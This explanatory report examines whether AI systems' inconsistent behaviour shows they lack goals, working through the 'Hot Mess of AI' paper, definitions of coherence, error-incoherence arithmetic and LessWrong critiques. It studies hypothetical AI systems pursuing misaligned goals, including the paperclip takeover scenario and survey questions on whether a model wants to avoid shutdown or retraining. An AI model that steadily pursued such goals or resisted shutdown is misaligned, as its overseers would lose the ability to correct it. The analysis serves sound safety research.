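# Inconsistent Behaviour and Goal-Directedness in AI Systems

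## The inference from inconsistent behaviour to having no goal

Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to bring about a certain outcome, changing its means when circumstances change. It matters in AI safety because the field's most serious scenarios involve a capable system working steadily towards an outcome that nobody wanted. But the AI systems people use often answer the same question in different ways, contradict themselves, and fail at tasks they managed an hour earlier. Some researchers infer that such systems pursue no stable goal, and find this somewhat reassuring.

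Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example of inconsistent behaviour in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. They also asked it ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but the model sometimes answered two and sometimes three. Assistants from other companies did no better, with answers as high as six and seven.

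### Models, runs and utility functions

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. This is called sampling. The random numbers come from a generator with a starting value, the seed, so changing the seed can change the answer even when the model stays the same. If the training text contained nothing useful about Kalai's birthday, the model spreads probability over many dates, and three samples will most likely give three different dates.

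A run, or sample, is one complete attempt by a model at a task, from prompt to final answer or action. A chatbot's run may produce only a short answer, such as a date. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a browser or a customer database. Its run can include dozens of actions, and a small difference early on may change everything it does afterwards.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. To say that a system maximizes expected utility is to say that it always takes the action with the highest average score, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

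EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome of that action, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose the utility is 1 for the right birthday and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models award points this way, and they hold the practice largely responsible for the models' guessing. A maximizer with no information about the birthday expects 1/365 of a point from naming any date and nothing from saying "I don't know". It would therefore name a date every time, but would have no reason to name the same date each time.

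### The inference in four steps

Set out in full, the reasoning from erratic behaviour to the absence of a harmful goal goes like this:

1. The system behaves inconsistently: on the same task it gives different answers, or takes different actions, from run to run.
2. A system with a goal would behave consistently.
3. So the system has no goal.
4. So it will not pursue a harmful one.

The argument is valid, because if having a goal guarantees consistent behaviour, a system that behaves inconsistently has no goal. Step 1 is an observation. Step 4 follows from step 3, although a system that pursues no harmful goal can still do a great deal of harm by accident. The step that needs testing is step 2, the claim that a system with a goal would behave consistently.

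The best-known argument of this kind is a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. The post challenges a familiar story about misalignment, where an AI's aims or behaviour depart from what people intended. In the story, the owner of a paperclip company tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine works out that the surest way is to overthrow governments and cover the Earth in factories. Sohl-Dickstein noticed that the story assumes a highly intelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", devoted to one well-defined goal to a degree no human or human institution has ever managed. He called his opposing hypothesis the hot mess theory: "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be."

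On his account, an AI could be misaligned because it narrowly pursues the wrong goal or because its actions do not pursue any consistent goal. He thinks the first would threaten human existence, while the second would bring dangers closer to industrial accidents or misinformation. He expects the second, partly because people are the cleverest animals known and they constantly sabotage themselves. He also argues that pursuing only one goal severely constrains a system, and he suspects this constraint becomes harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex. He backed the hypothesis with a small survey of colleagues' judgements, which he described as a pilot.

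The four steps are blunter than Sohl-Dickstein's post. He describes tendencies and lists ways he might be wrong, but he makes the same central inference. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, has since added measurements. It concludes from repeated runs that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, expects this claim to enter governance discussions, where it would support advising organizations to work on preventing accidents rather than on constraining misaligned goals. Kinne takes the measurements seriously but argues that the advice does not follow from them.

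### Why the inference is attractive

The evidence for step 1 is strong and points the way Sohl-Dickstein says it does. He observes that when language models do something unexpected, they are almost never pursuing a clear rival goal in place of their instructions. Their behaviour is ill-conceived, and it changes with the phrasing of the prompt, the sampling technique and the seed. Intuitively, this is a poor fit for a system with its own goals, because such a system would keep pursuing them when the prompt was reworded.

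Newer models still behave inconsistently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the latest from spring 2026, on general research questions that require web browsing and file handling, and on simulated airline customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most likely token. Runs still differed, because rounding in the arithmetic and the load on shared servers can slightly change the probabilities.

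Each task's consistency score was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, four out of five gives 0.36, and three out of five gives 0.04. Average scores were low for all 15 models, and on the research tasks they had barely changed over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. A model that fails every time also scores 1, which is a reason to be cautious about treating consistency as a sign of purpose.

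Rewording a prompt can itself change a model's output. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote each task in five ways, imitating hurried users with typos and abbreviations but keeping the meaning the same, and several models did markedly worse on the research questions. According to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), the template (the standard wording around a question) can affect a model's raw output scores more than the question does.

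*When Stability Fails* (2026) shows that randomness is not the only source of inconsistent behaviour. The experiment gave models a fixed set of candidate genes and asked for a ranked list of twenty, using two prompts that meant nearly the same thing. For some models the two lists overlapped almost completely, and for others hardly at all. The lists differed between prompts even in some models that gave almost the same list each time a prompt was repeated. A test that only repeats one prompt would have classed those models as consistent.

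Hägele and colleagues give an example that bears directly on harmful goals. They print a series of answers from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, to a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. The model switched between the two options on almost every sample. If a drive to stay switched on were steering its answers, one might expect a steady preference here. The example is extreme, chosen because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, but it illustrates why inconsistent answers can seem to show that a model has no goal.

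### A fixed end and varying means

Whether a system with a goal would behave consistently depends on what having a goal looks like from the outside. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James gave an answer that still works. Iron filings fly straight to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go round the edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds some other way past. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on what happens to be in the way, while Romeo keeps the same end and can change his path without limit.

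James makes the same point with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles that rise under an inverted jar of water stay lodged beneath its bottom. A frog in the same position explores restlessly until it happens to swim down and out past the rim, which James describes as "the fixed end, the varying means".

James meant this as a test for the presence of mind. The definition of goal-directedness at the start of this section uses only the part about observable behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness or desire. James also recognised that blind mechanism can produce useful results, as most people suppose it does in digestion or the growth of plants. He says a physiologist becomes confident that intelligence is involved only when the useful result persists after the machinery is changed. In the standard example, a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot. If that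 foot is cut off, the frog will often use its left foot instead. James leaves open whether this proves intelligence in the spinal cord, but his method is to change the conditions and see whether the outcome stays the same.

On this definition, the claim that a system with a goal would behave consistently is false as it stands. An observer who recorded only routes would find the filings perfectly consistent and Romeo inconsistent. Variation in means can be a sign that a system has a goal. Sameness can also be a sign that it has none, which *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, illustrates with a rock. The rock would count as extremely coherent if coherence meant doing the same thing every time.

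Romeo changes his path because a wall has gone up, whereas nothing relevant changed between one request to DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday and the next, and none of its three answers was right. Step 2 holds only as the narrower claim that a system with a goal tends to bring about the same outcome, by whatever route. Applying that claim requires knowing which outcome to look at. The three answers are scattered and useless as attempts to state the right date, but they are consistent as attempts to give some date rather than admit ignorance, which is the behaviour that exam-style scoring rewards. That consistency doesn't prove that the system has a goal either, but it shows how much the judgement of whether a system behaves consistently depends on how its behaviour is described.

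The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested do not clearly match either the filings or the frog. Across runs they chose similar types of action but in a different order, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a problem. This resembles varying the means to a fixed end. But the agents also succeeded at a task on some runs and failed at it on others, which a fixed end should have prevented, at least where the agent was able to reach it.

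### What to check before drawing the conclusion

Assessing this inference starts with defining coherence, which can mean giving similar answers across runs, having preferences that fit a utility function, sticking to one goal over time, or being predictable to an observer. In a reply to the LessWrong critique of *The Hot Mess of AI*, a co-author granted that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what the paper studied, and that the paper did not cover other relevant notions of coherence.

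The next question is what the study measured. It may have recorded the route, the final answer, or only whether the answer was right, and the birthday case shows that these measures can give different results. Then one has to ask what else could explain the variation. Ignorance can explain it, and so can indifference between options that serve a goal equally well, like the 365 equally promising dates.

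The last thing to check is whether the judgement depends on the observer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a formal measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that, roughly, a system is goal-directed to the extent that treating it as pursuing a goal helps to predict what it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) replies that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because it is hard to say what the goal is. A tennis player, for example, may be trying to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win before a certain time. Sohl-Dickstein raises a related doubt about his own theory, which is that people may judge clever creatures incoherent only because they cannot follow what the creatures are up to. He suggests that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but that we understand fewer of the things it does.

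## Four meanings of coherence

An AI system can be coherent in one of the four senses and incoherent in another, and establishing each requires a different kind of evidence.

### What each meaning describes

Cross-sample consistency is how alike a model's answers or actions are when it attempts the same task many times. It is a property of a set of runs, so a single run cannot reveal it. One simple way to put a number on it is the chance that two runs picked at random end the same way:

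agreement = Σ p(o)²

Here p(o) is the share of runs that end in outcome o. A model that answers B nine times in ten and C otherwise scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that picks a birthday at random from 365 dates scores about 0.003.

The evidence comes from repeating a task, so researchers have to decide what counts as the same task. Hägele and colleagues used a new random seed for every sample. On two sets of exam-style questions, they also changed the worked examples before each question. Some of the variation in those results may therefore come from the examples rather than the sampling.

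The co-author who suggested the name "cross-sample error-consistency" distinguished it from similarity among the errors within a single transcript (the record of one run). For example, an agent might misread a file early in a run and build all its later work on the mistake. Its errors in that run would be closely related, even if it read the file correctly on the next attempt.

A set of choices has preference coherence when it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Roughly, the agent must be able to compare any two options, its rankings must not be circular, and it must treat gambles in a regular way. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility.

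To test for preference coherence, a researcher needs many choices between different options, including gambles, because a single choice cannot contradict anything. The axioms don't limit what the agent may want. They also apply only to its preferences at one moment, so an agent could satisfy them both today and tomorrow but want opposite things on the two days.

Stable pursuit means keeping to one goal over time despite obstacles and distractions. It is a property of a course of action, which often fits within one run, though an agent that keeps notes may carry a task through several. Success alone is weak evidence of stable pursuit, because the agent may not have faced any obstacles or distractions. A tester learns more by blocking the obvious route, offering a tempting side task or trying to talk the agent out of the job, and then checking whether it returns to the goal.

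Some writers combine preference coherence and stable pursuit in one demanding standard. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), the forum writer DragonGod says a system has "strong coherence" if its ultimate goals never change and its decisions roughly maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function. DragonGod argues, with low confidence, that neither animals nor sophisticated AI systems work like this, and that their values are influences that come and go with the context.

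One reply to the post proposes a weaker standard, on which an agent becomes more coherent as those influences stop interfering with each other. An agent could remove many of its contradictions this way without coming to maximize a single utility function. Evidence against strong coherence is therefore not evidence that a system has no goals.

Observer predictability is how well a particular observer can foresee what an agent will do. It depends on both the agent and the observer, so a claim that an agent is predictable must specify the observer. To measure it, the observer writes down forecasts in advance and compares them with what happens. For example, a user who asks a chatbot for a stranger's birthday cannot tell which date it will give, but an engineer with a copy of the model, the seed and identical hardware can work out the date beforehand, provided the arithmetic runs in exactly the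 same way.

### Five systems compared

The table rates five simple systems on all four meanings. The entry is "does not apply" where a system has nothing to assess in a given test.

| System | Cross-sample consistency | Preference coherence | Stable pursuit | Observer predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that answers "B" to every question | Complete | Does not apply | Does not apply | High for anyone who has seen a few answers |
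| A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random | Low for moves | Yes | High | Low for the next move, high for the long-run mix |
| An agent that pays to go round a circle of preferences | High | No | Low | High |
| A perfect player of chess endgames | High for results, sometimes lower for moves | Yes | High | High for the result; for the moves, it depends on the observer |
| A model each of whose runs firmly pursues a different goal | Low | Yes within a run, usually no across runs | High within a run, none across runs | Low beforehand, higher once the run is under way |

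The program that always answers "B" gives the same output on every run, so its behaviour is easy to predict. But it has no preferences to test. If someone asks whether it would like tea or coffee, it picks whichever drink is labelled B. One could assign it a utility function that rewards printing B, but one could just as easily assign a doorbell a utility function that rewards ringing. Stable pursuit doesn't apply either, because the program has no other action to try if something stops it from printing B.

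The rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move with probability one third, which leaves an opponent no pattern to exploit, so two games open with the same move only a third of the time. The player can still have orderly preferences, ranking a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, because choosing at random among equally good moves breaks no axiom. The rating for stable pursuit assumes that the player keeps to this strategy through a losing streak. Without access to the source of the randomness, an observer can't expect to guess the next move more than one time in three, but can forecast that each move will make up about a third of a long match. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that such a player would score as heavily incoherent on the paper's measure however well it played.

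The agent with circular preferences pays a penny to swap a pear for an apple, another to swap the apple for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for the original pear. It makes the same trades every time, so it is consistent across runs. If its tastes stayed the same throughout, no utility function over fruit and money can describe its choices. It rates low on stable pursuit because each trade gives up what the last one obtained, although the rating would change if it wanted the trading itself. It's also predictable, so a dealer could make a steady profit from it.

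Chess software can play endgames with few pieces perfectly by looking up each position in a precomputed table. It chooses a win over a draw and a draw over a loss. From a won position it wins every time, however the opponent defends, though it may choose different moves in different games when several are equally good. A chess player who knows that the position is won can predict the result but usually not the moves, while a second program with the same table and the same rule for choosing between equal moves can predict both.

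The last system might work single-mindedly to save money in one run and, from the same prompt, work just as hard to give it away in the next. The choices within each run may fit a utility function, but the two sets contradict each other when an observer pools them. The system gets past obstacles within a run but keeps to no goal across runs. An observer is unlikely to identify the goal beforehand but may well do so after watching the first few actions. David Johnston, another commenter on the critique, doubts that such a system could stay competent, because an agent that lost track of the goal it picked yesterday would be liable to pick a new one today and end up flailing.

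Ranking these systems by cross-sample consistency alone would put the "B" program and the fruit trader above the rock-paper-scissors player, even though only the player pursues a goal sensibly.

### Relative and absolute coherence

RobertM's critique of *The Hot Mess of AI* started a long debate on LessWrong about which meaning of coherence people had in mind. RobertM argued that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary English sense. Several commenters agreed. One of them added that the critics were probably making a similar mistake, and proposed two new names to help keep the ideas apart.

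This commenter defines relative coherence as how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. An agent has low relative coherence if its activities are poorly coordinated, or if it could gain a lot just by shifting effort from one to another. Absolute coherence is the ability to combine many things, for example by organizing many actions towards one task over a long time.

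The commenter's example is Google, which can do far more now than when it had fewer than ten employees but was probably more coherent in the relative sense then. Similarly, a student who learns a textbook's theorems superficially can solve new problems, but the new knowledge may be poorly connected to the rest of what the student knows. In both cases relative coherence falls as capability rises. The commenter therefore thinks the people in Sohl-Dickstein's survey were mostly right when they tended to rate cleverer entities as less coherent.

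They may have been right about something that has little to do with danger. The commenter imagines a young civilization of orcas choosing its neighbours. The orcas would be much safer next to a nematode, a tiny worm with a simple life, than next to humans, even if the worm is better organized for its size. Absolute coherence is closer to what the orcas should worry about.

Neither notion matches any of the four meanings exactly. Relative coherence is closest to preference coherence, since the fruit trader is an extreme case of an agent that could do better by rearranging what it already does. But relative coherence also covers an agent's internal organization, which its choices may not reveal. Absolute coherence resembles stable pursuit on a large scale. A thermostat that holds a room at one temperature shows a kind of stable pursuit, but it has little absolute coherence because it puts very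 few things together.

Error-incoherence, the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, is relative in another way, because it is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. As Hägele and colleagues point out, it can rise while the model makes fewer errors overall. A more incoherent model is therefore not necessarily worse at getting things done.

The critics face the charge that many arguments for AI risk also rely on coherence without saying which kind. The commenter who proposed the two names thinks it a serious mistake to argue that the first human-level AI will be incoherent and then conclude that the danger is small, but finds the mistake understandable because people warning of danger have relied so heavily on the same word. Some people who warn of danger do not rely on it. In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one participant rejected the premise that most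 work on AI risk expects AIs to be less of a mess than people are, and was planning for AIs about as messy as humans, at least at first.

In one example of the confusion, a commenter in the LessWrong thread called the paper's premise ridiculous because AI companies are so eager to do well on a benchmark from the evaluation group METR. The commenter described the benchmark as measuring how long models maintain coherence. That is an argument about stable pursuit. A model could stay on task for longer than its predecessors and still fail in a different way each time it failed.

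Another contributor addressed the point more directly, conceding that some kinds of intelligence can grow without long-term coherence but arguing that this hardly matters because the industry is deliberately building the kind that needs it. This is a reasonable argument about where AI development is heading, but it does not affect the paper's measurements.

Sohl-Dickstein's survey also seems to have mixed different meanings of coherence. A commenter noted that Sohl-Dickstein explained the term to respondents through three questions: how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how free the entity is of self-undermining behaviour. The commenter suspects that the questions about utility and goals made respondents think of something that wants one specific thing, which would explain why they judged a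 thermostat more coherent than Google.

The commenter distinguishes this from self-undermining behaviour, such as that of a person who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment without ever learning from the record. An agent with complicated, loosely related values might not undermine itself in this way. If this is right, the survey's finding may partly reflect cleverer entities having more complicated goals. The commenter who proposed relative and absolute coherence accepted the criticism and admitted that they might have added still more notions of coherence.

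### McDermott's warning

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described the underlying problem in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. In a blog post with the same title, Paine (2009) summarizes the paper as a call for AI researchers to stop repeating mistakes caused by sloppy thinking if they want the field to stay credible.

One of those mistakes was to give parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and may mislead himself most of all. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's advice, by way of the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

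*Truly Part of You*, an essay on what it takes for a program to represent an idea, quotes a similar test from McDermott. Some programs of the period recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking a label HAPPINESS to a label STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested replacing STATE-OF-MIND with G1073. The program then records only that happiness is a G1073, which he thought "looks much more dubious".

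A commenter on RobertM's critique saw the same mistake in the paper's use of "incoherence". In this mistake, researchers define a new quantity, name it after something familiar, run experiments on it, and then announce discoveries about the familiar thing. To justify that last step, they would have to show that the two are alike in the respects that matter. Social scientists call this a question of construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is named after. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* mentions this objection separately from the question of whether the experiments support the paper's conclusion.

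We can apply McDermott's test by calling the ratio of variance to total error G1073. The paper's most robust finding is that the G1073 of a model's errors rises as the model reasons for longer or takes more actions. Its conclusion is that future AIs are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Stated this way, the conclusion needs an argument to connect it to the finding. That need is easy to miss when the word "incoherent" describes both the errors and the AI.

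Johnston connects the measure with the conclusion through an argument that people can examine, rather than through a shared name. A very capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it, so it would have no reason to act differently each time, and its failures would tend to be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against such a system, except where acting at random serves the goal at least as well. Johnston doesn't claim to know how strong this evidence is.

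Hägele and colleagues have since adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, they also acknowledge that they need well-defined targets, such as correct answers or software tests, to measure bias and variance rigorously. This limits what they can say about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. Even the narrower term may be too broad. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

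The revised post still illustrates its findings with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. This is a failure of stable pursuit within a single run. A model that got distracted in the same way and caused the same meltdown on every run would fail just as badly at stable pursuit, but its error-incoherence would be zero. Evaluating a claim that an AI system is incoherent therefore requires checking which sense of incoherence is meant and whether the conclusion uses the same one.

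## Measuring how much errors vary between runs

Error-incoherence, the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, comes from a standard way of dividing up a predictor's mistakes:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the predictor's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually average over many copies of a model, each trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and averaged over repeated runs of the same task. They then calculated:

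error-incoherence = variance / error

The score is 0 if the model makes the same error on every run. It is 1 if individual answers are wrong but their average is exactly right. The score for a set of questions is the sum of their variances divided by the sum of their errors, so a question the model usually gets wrong counts for more than one it nearly always gets right.

They interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal and variance as behaviour with no consistent outcome. A few simple cases show how far the score supports that interpretation.

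### A near-perfect answerer and a guesser

For a question with four options, A to D, we can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If A is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and those of the correct answer, which is 0 for A and 2 for any other option.

A model that always chooses B has an error of 2 and no variance, so it scores 0.

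A model that guesses evenly among four options has an average answer of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Its bias² is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. It is wrong three times in four, and each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so its average error is ¾ × 2 = 1.5. The remaining 0.75 is variance, which is half the error, so the score is 0.5.

Now suppose a model chooses A 90% of the time and B otherwise. Its average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), which gives a bias² of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Its average error is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which leaves 0.18 for the variance. The score is 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9, so the model counts as more incoherent than a guesser even though it is right 90% of the time.

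More generally, if a model always picks the same wrong option when it errs, its score on a question equals its accuracy. With accuracy p, the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the error is 2(1 − p), so the score, variance divided by error, is p. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% therefore raises the score from 0.9 to 0.99, even though the answers vary much less.

The variance itself, which equals 1 minus the agreement score from the previous section, falls as it should, from 0.18 to about 0.02 in this example. Dividing it by the error gives a higher score because the error falls even faster. The consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use, (2p − 1)², puts the two models in the expected order, with 0.64 for the one that is right 90% of the time and 0.25 for the guesser.

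Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio deliberately. They wanted to know what a model's errors are like, however rare those errors are.

The paper's main figures for multiple-choice questions use a version based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the error of a run is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right option. A run that answers with a single letter gives the other options a probability of 0. The negative logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the software replaces each 0 with about a trillionth. It also averages the runs with a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. Because the replacement values are so small, the average puts almost all the probability on the model's most common answer.

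Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that whenever the most common answer is right, the bias practically vanishes and the score is close to 1, however rarely the model errs. They ran the paper's released code on made-up sets of nine answers to a three-option question. Eight right answers and one wrong one scored 1.000, while one right answer and eight identical wrong ones scored 0.125.

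Applying both versions to the four-option question gives these scores:

| How the model answers | Bias² (squared error) | Variance (squared error) | Score (squared error) | Score (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

The KL column applies to single-letter answers. For the main results on the Anthropic and OpenAI models, Hägele and colleagues asked for a probability for every option, which let an uncertain model divide probability among the options instead of giving different letters in different runs. They report that both formats, and the squared-error version, showed the same overall pattern.

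### The models and tasks

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several generations since.

Two of the tests were multiple-choice exams, GPQA on graduate-level science and MMLU on general knowledge. The researchers ran each question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. To save computing time, they used 100 MMLU questions per subject, or 5,700 in all.

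SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from software projects. An agent edits the code, and automatic tests check the result. The researchers ran each model 30 times on the whole set and recorded whether each test passed or failed. Bias then reflects tests that the agent's code regularly fails, and variance reflects tests that it passes on only some runs.

A fourth set of questions was about safety, for example whether the model wants to avoid being shut down or would accept changes to its training objective. The researchers measured error against the answer labelled as safe. They also asked the questions without answer options, converted the written answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how much these lists varied. For the written answers, they could measure variance but not bias, because there was no right answer to compare them with.

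To check whether 30 runs were enough, repeated samples were drawn from 100 runs of o3-mini on GPQA. The averages for the whole exam stabilised at around 30 runs, but the figures for single questions may not have.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained their own small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each learned to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves a point step by step towards the lowest place on a bowl-shaped surface. The network read the point's position as a string of digits and predicted the next step. The researchers then gave each trained network 4,096 starting points, let it take 2,048 steps from each, and measured how far from the bottom the point ended up.

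In that experiment the network always chose the most likely digit, so a given starting point would always produce the same path. The variance there measures differences between starting points, whereas in the other experiments it measures differences between attempts at the same task.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, it was higher for problems where the agent took more actions. On GPQA, it rose with reasoning length in nearly the same way for Qwen3 models of different sizes, although the larger ones were more accurate.

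One concern is that models reason longer on harder questions, and in these experiments their accuracy did fall as reasoning grew longer. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested two newer models, both GPT-5.6, on choices that arise partway through long projects, and both wrote most on the questions where they were least accurate. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called the finding trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes but nobody expects them to produce more misalignment, so the share of failures due to mistakes must rise.

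That objection is hasty because mistakes can be consistent. A model with a firm misconception gives the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias. The objection also conflicts with the arithmetic above. Lower accuracy alone would reduce the score, but the score rose as accuracy fell, so something else must have changed between the groups. The wrong answers on hard questions may have been more scattered. Or the few errors on easy questions may have come mostly from items that the model always missed, including any with a mistake in the answer key. The calculation assumes the key has no mistakes.

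A second comparison controls for differences between questions. The researchers split the runs on each GPQA question into those with longer reasoning than the median and those with shorter reasoning, and did the same for SWE-bench using the number of actions. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. The researchers call this natural overthinking.

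Another critic on LessWrong accepted the correlation but offered a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument may support only one or two answers, while a longer chain of plausible reasoning could lead to any of the possible answers. This property of the questions would make answers vary more in longer runs, whichever model was answering, and the experiment can't rule that out.

Another result fits that explanation better than the idea that reasoning itself makes answers less consistent. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget in the models' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone caused the inconsistency, error-incoherence should have risen. An unusually long run may instead be a symptom of a question with several plausible answers or of a model that keeps revising its answer. To look for signs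 of such revision, the researchers counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" as it reasoned. More frequent use went with more incoherent errors on MMLU, but there was no clear relationship on GPQA.

For agents, early differences can build up unless something corrects them, which is a more direct reason why longer runs might end differently. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding-agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Runs of the same configuration diverged within the first few percent of the text they generated, which left most of the run for the difference to grow.

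*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that most of the incoherence in long runs comes from agents losing track of something they read near the start. It proposes testing this on failures already collected, by repeating the forgotten information just before the decision that went wrong. If the agent then decides correctly, it had the right aim and lost the information. Other failures might disappear when the agent gets an explicit chance to ask for information it never looked for. The paper would attribute the remaining failures to badly calibrated values, and predicts there will be few of them.

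Averaging over several attempts, known as ensembling, reduces variance. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size while bias stayed about the same, so error-incoherence dropped. The same would happen with a pure guesser. Averaging ten guesses on the four-option question cuts the variance from 0.75 to 0.075 and leaves the bias² at 0.75, so error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.09 even though the averaged answer is no better informed than a single guess. Hägele and colleagues also note that averaging rarely suits an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually cannot undo its actions and start again.

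### The dispute over model size

*The Hot Mess of AI* reports that in several settings, larger and more capable models are more incoherent than smaller ones.

One comparison covers Qwen3 models on MMLU, with the questions grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but rose on the hardest group, although the researchers describe the trend on that group as noisy. Bias fell at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. When the researchers repeated the test with two other open model families, error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

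In the experiment with imitation optimizers, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger. The paper concludes that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The remaining evidence is Sohl-Dickstein's survey. Four people drew up lists of 60 entities, from AI models to organizations. Five other people ranked the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first group had ranked them as more intelligent.

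RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the results on size were mixed at best. With Gemma 3 on MMLU, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. A co-author replied that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings in the paper's summary figure show a robust positive relationship between size and error-incoherence. Those two are the survey and the imitation optimizers. The third, where the results are mixed, is the only one that measures working language models.

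The co-author also gave a weaker version of the claim, which is that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent. The paper's scores do support that. Graham and colleagues then asked whether the scores support any conclusion about consistency. They took the raw answers from all three open families and calculated four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over the options
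- how often two answers to the same question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often the model misses a question it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher in the largest model than in the smallest for both Qwen3 and Gemma 3. All four alternative measures were lower in the largest model, in every family. The same was true on GPQA.

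The conflict comes from the KL score's denominator. When each answer is a single letter, the score for a set of questions is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual choice, divided by the number of wrong answers. With ten questions and ten runs of each, a small model might always get five questions wrong and answer the other five correctly seven times in ten. It departs from its usual choice 15 times and gives 65 wrong answers, so it scores 0.23. A larger model might always get one question wrong and four right, and answer the other five correctly eight times in ten. Its answers are steadier, departing from its usual choice only 10 times, but it scores 0.50 because it gives only 20 wrong answers.

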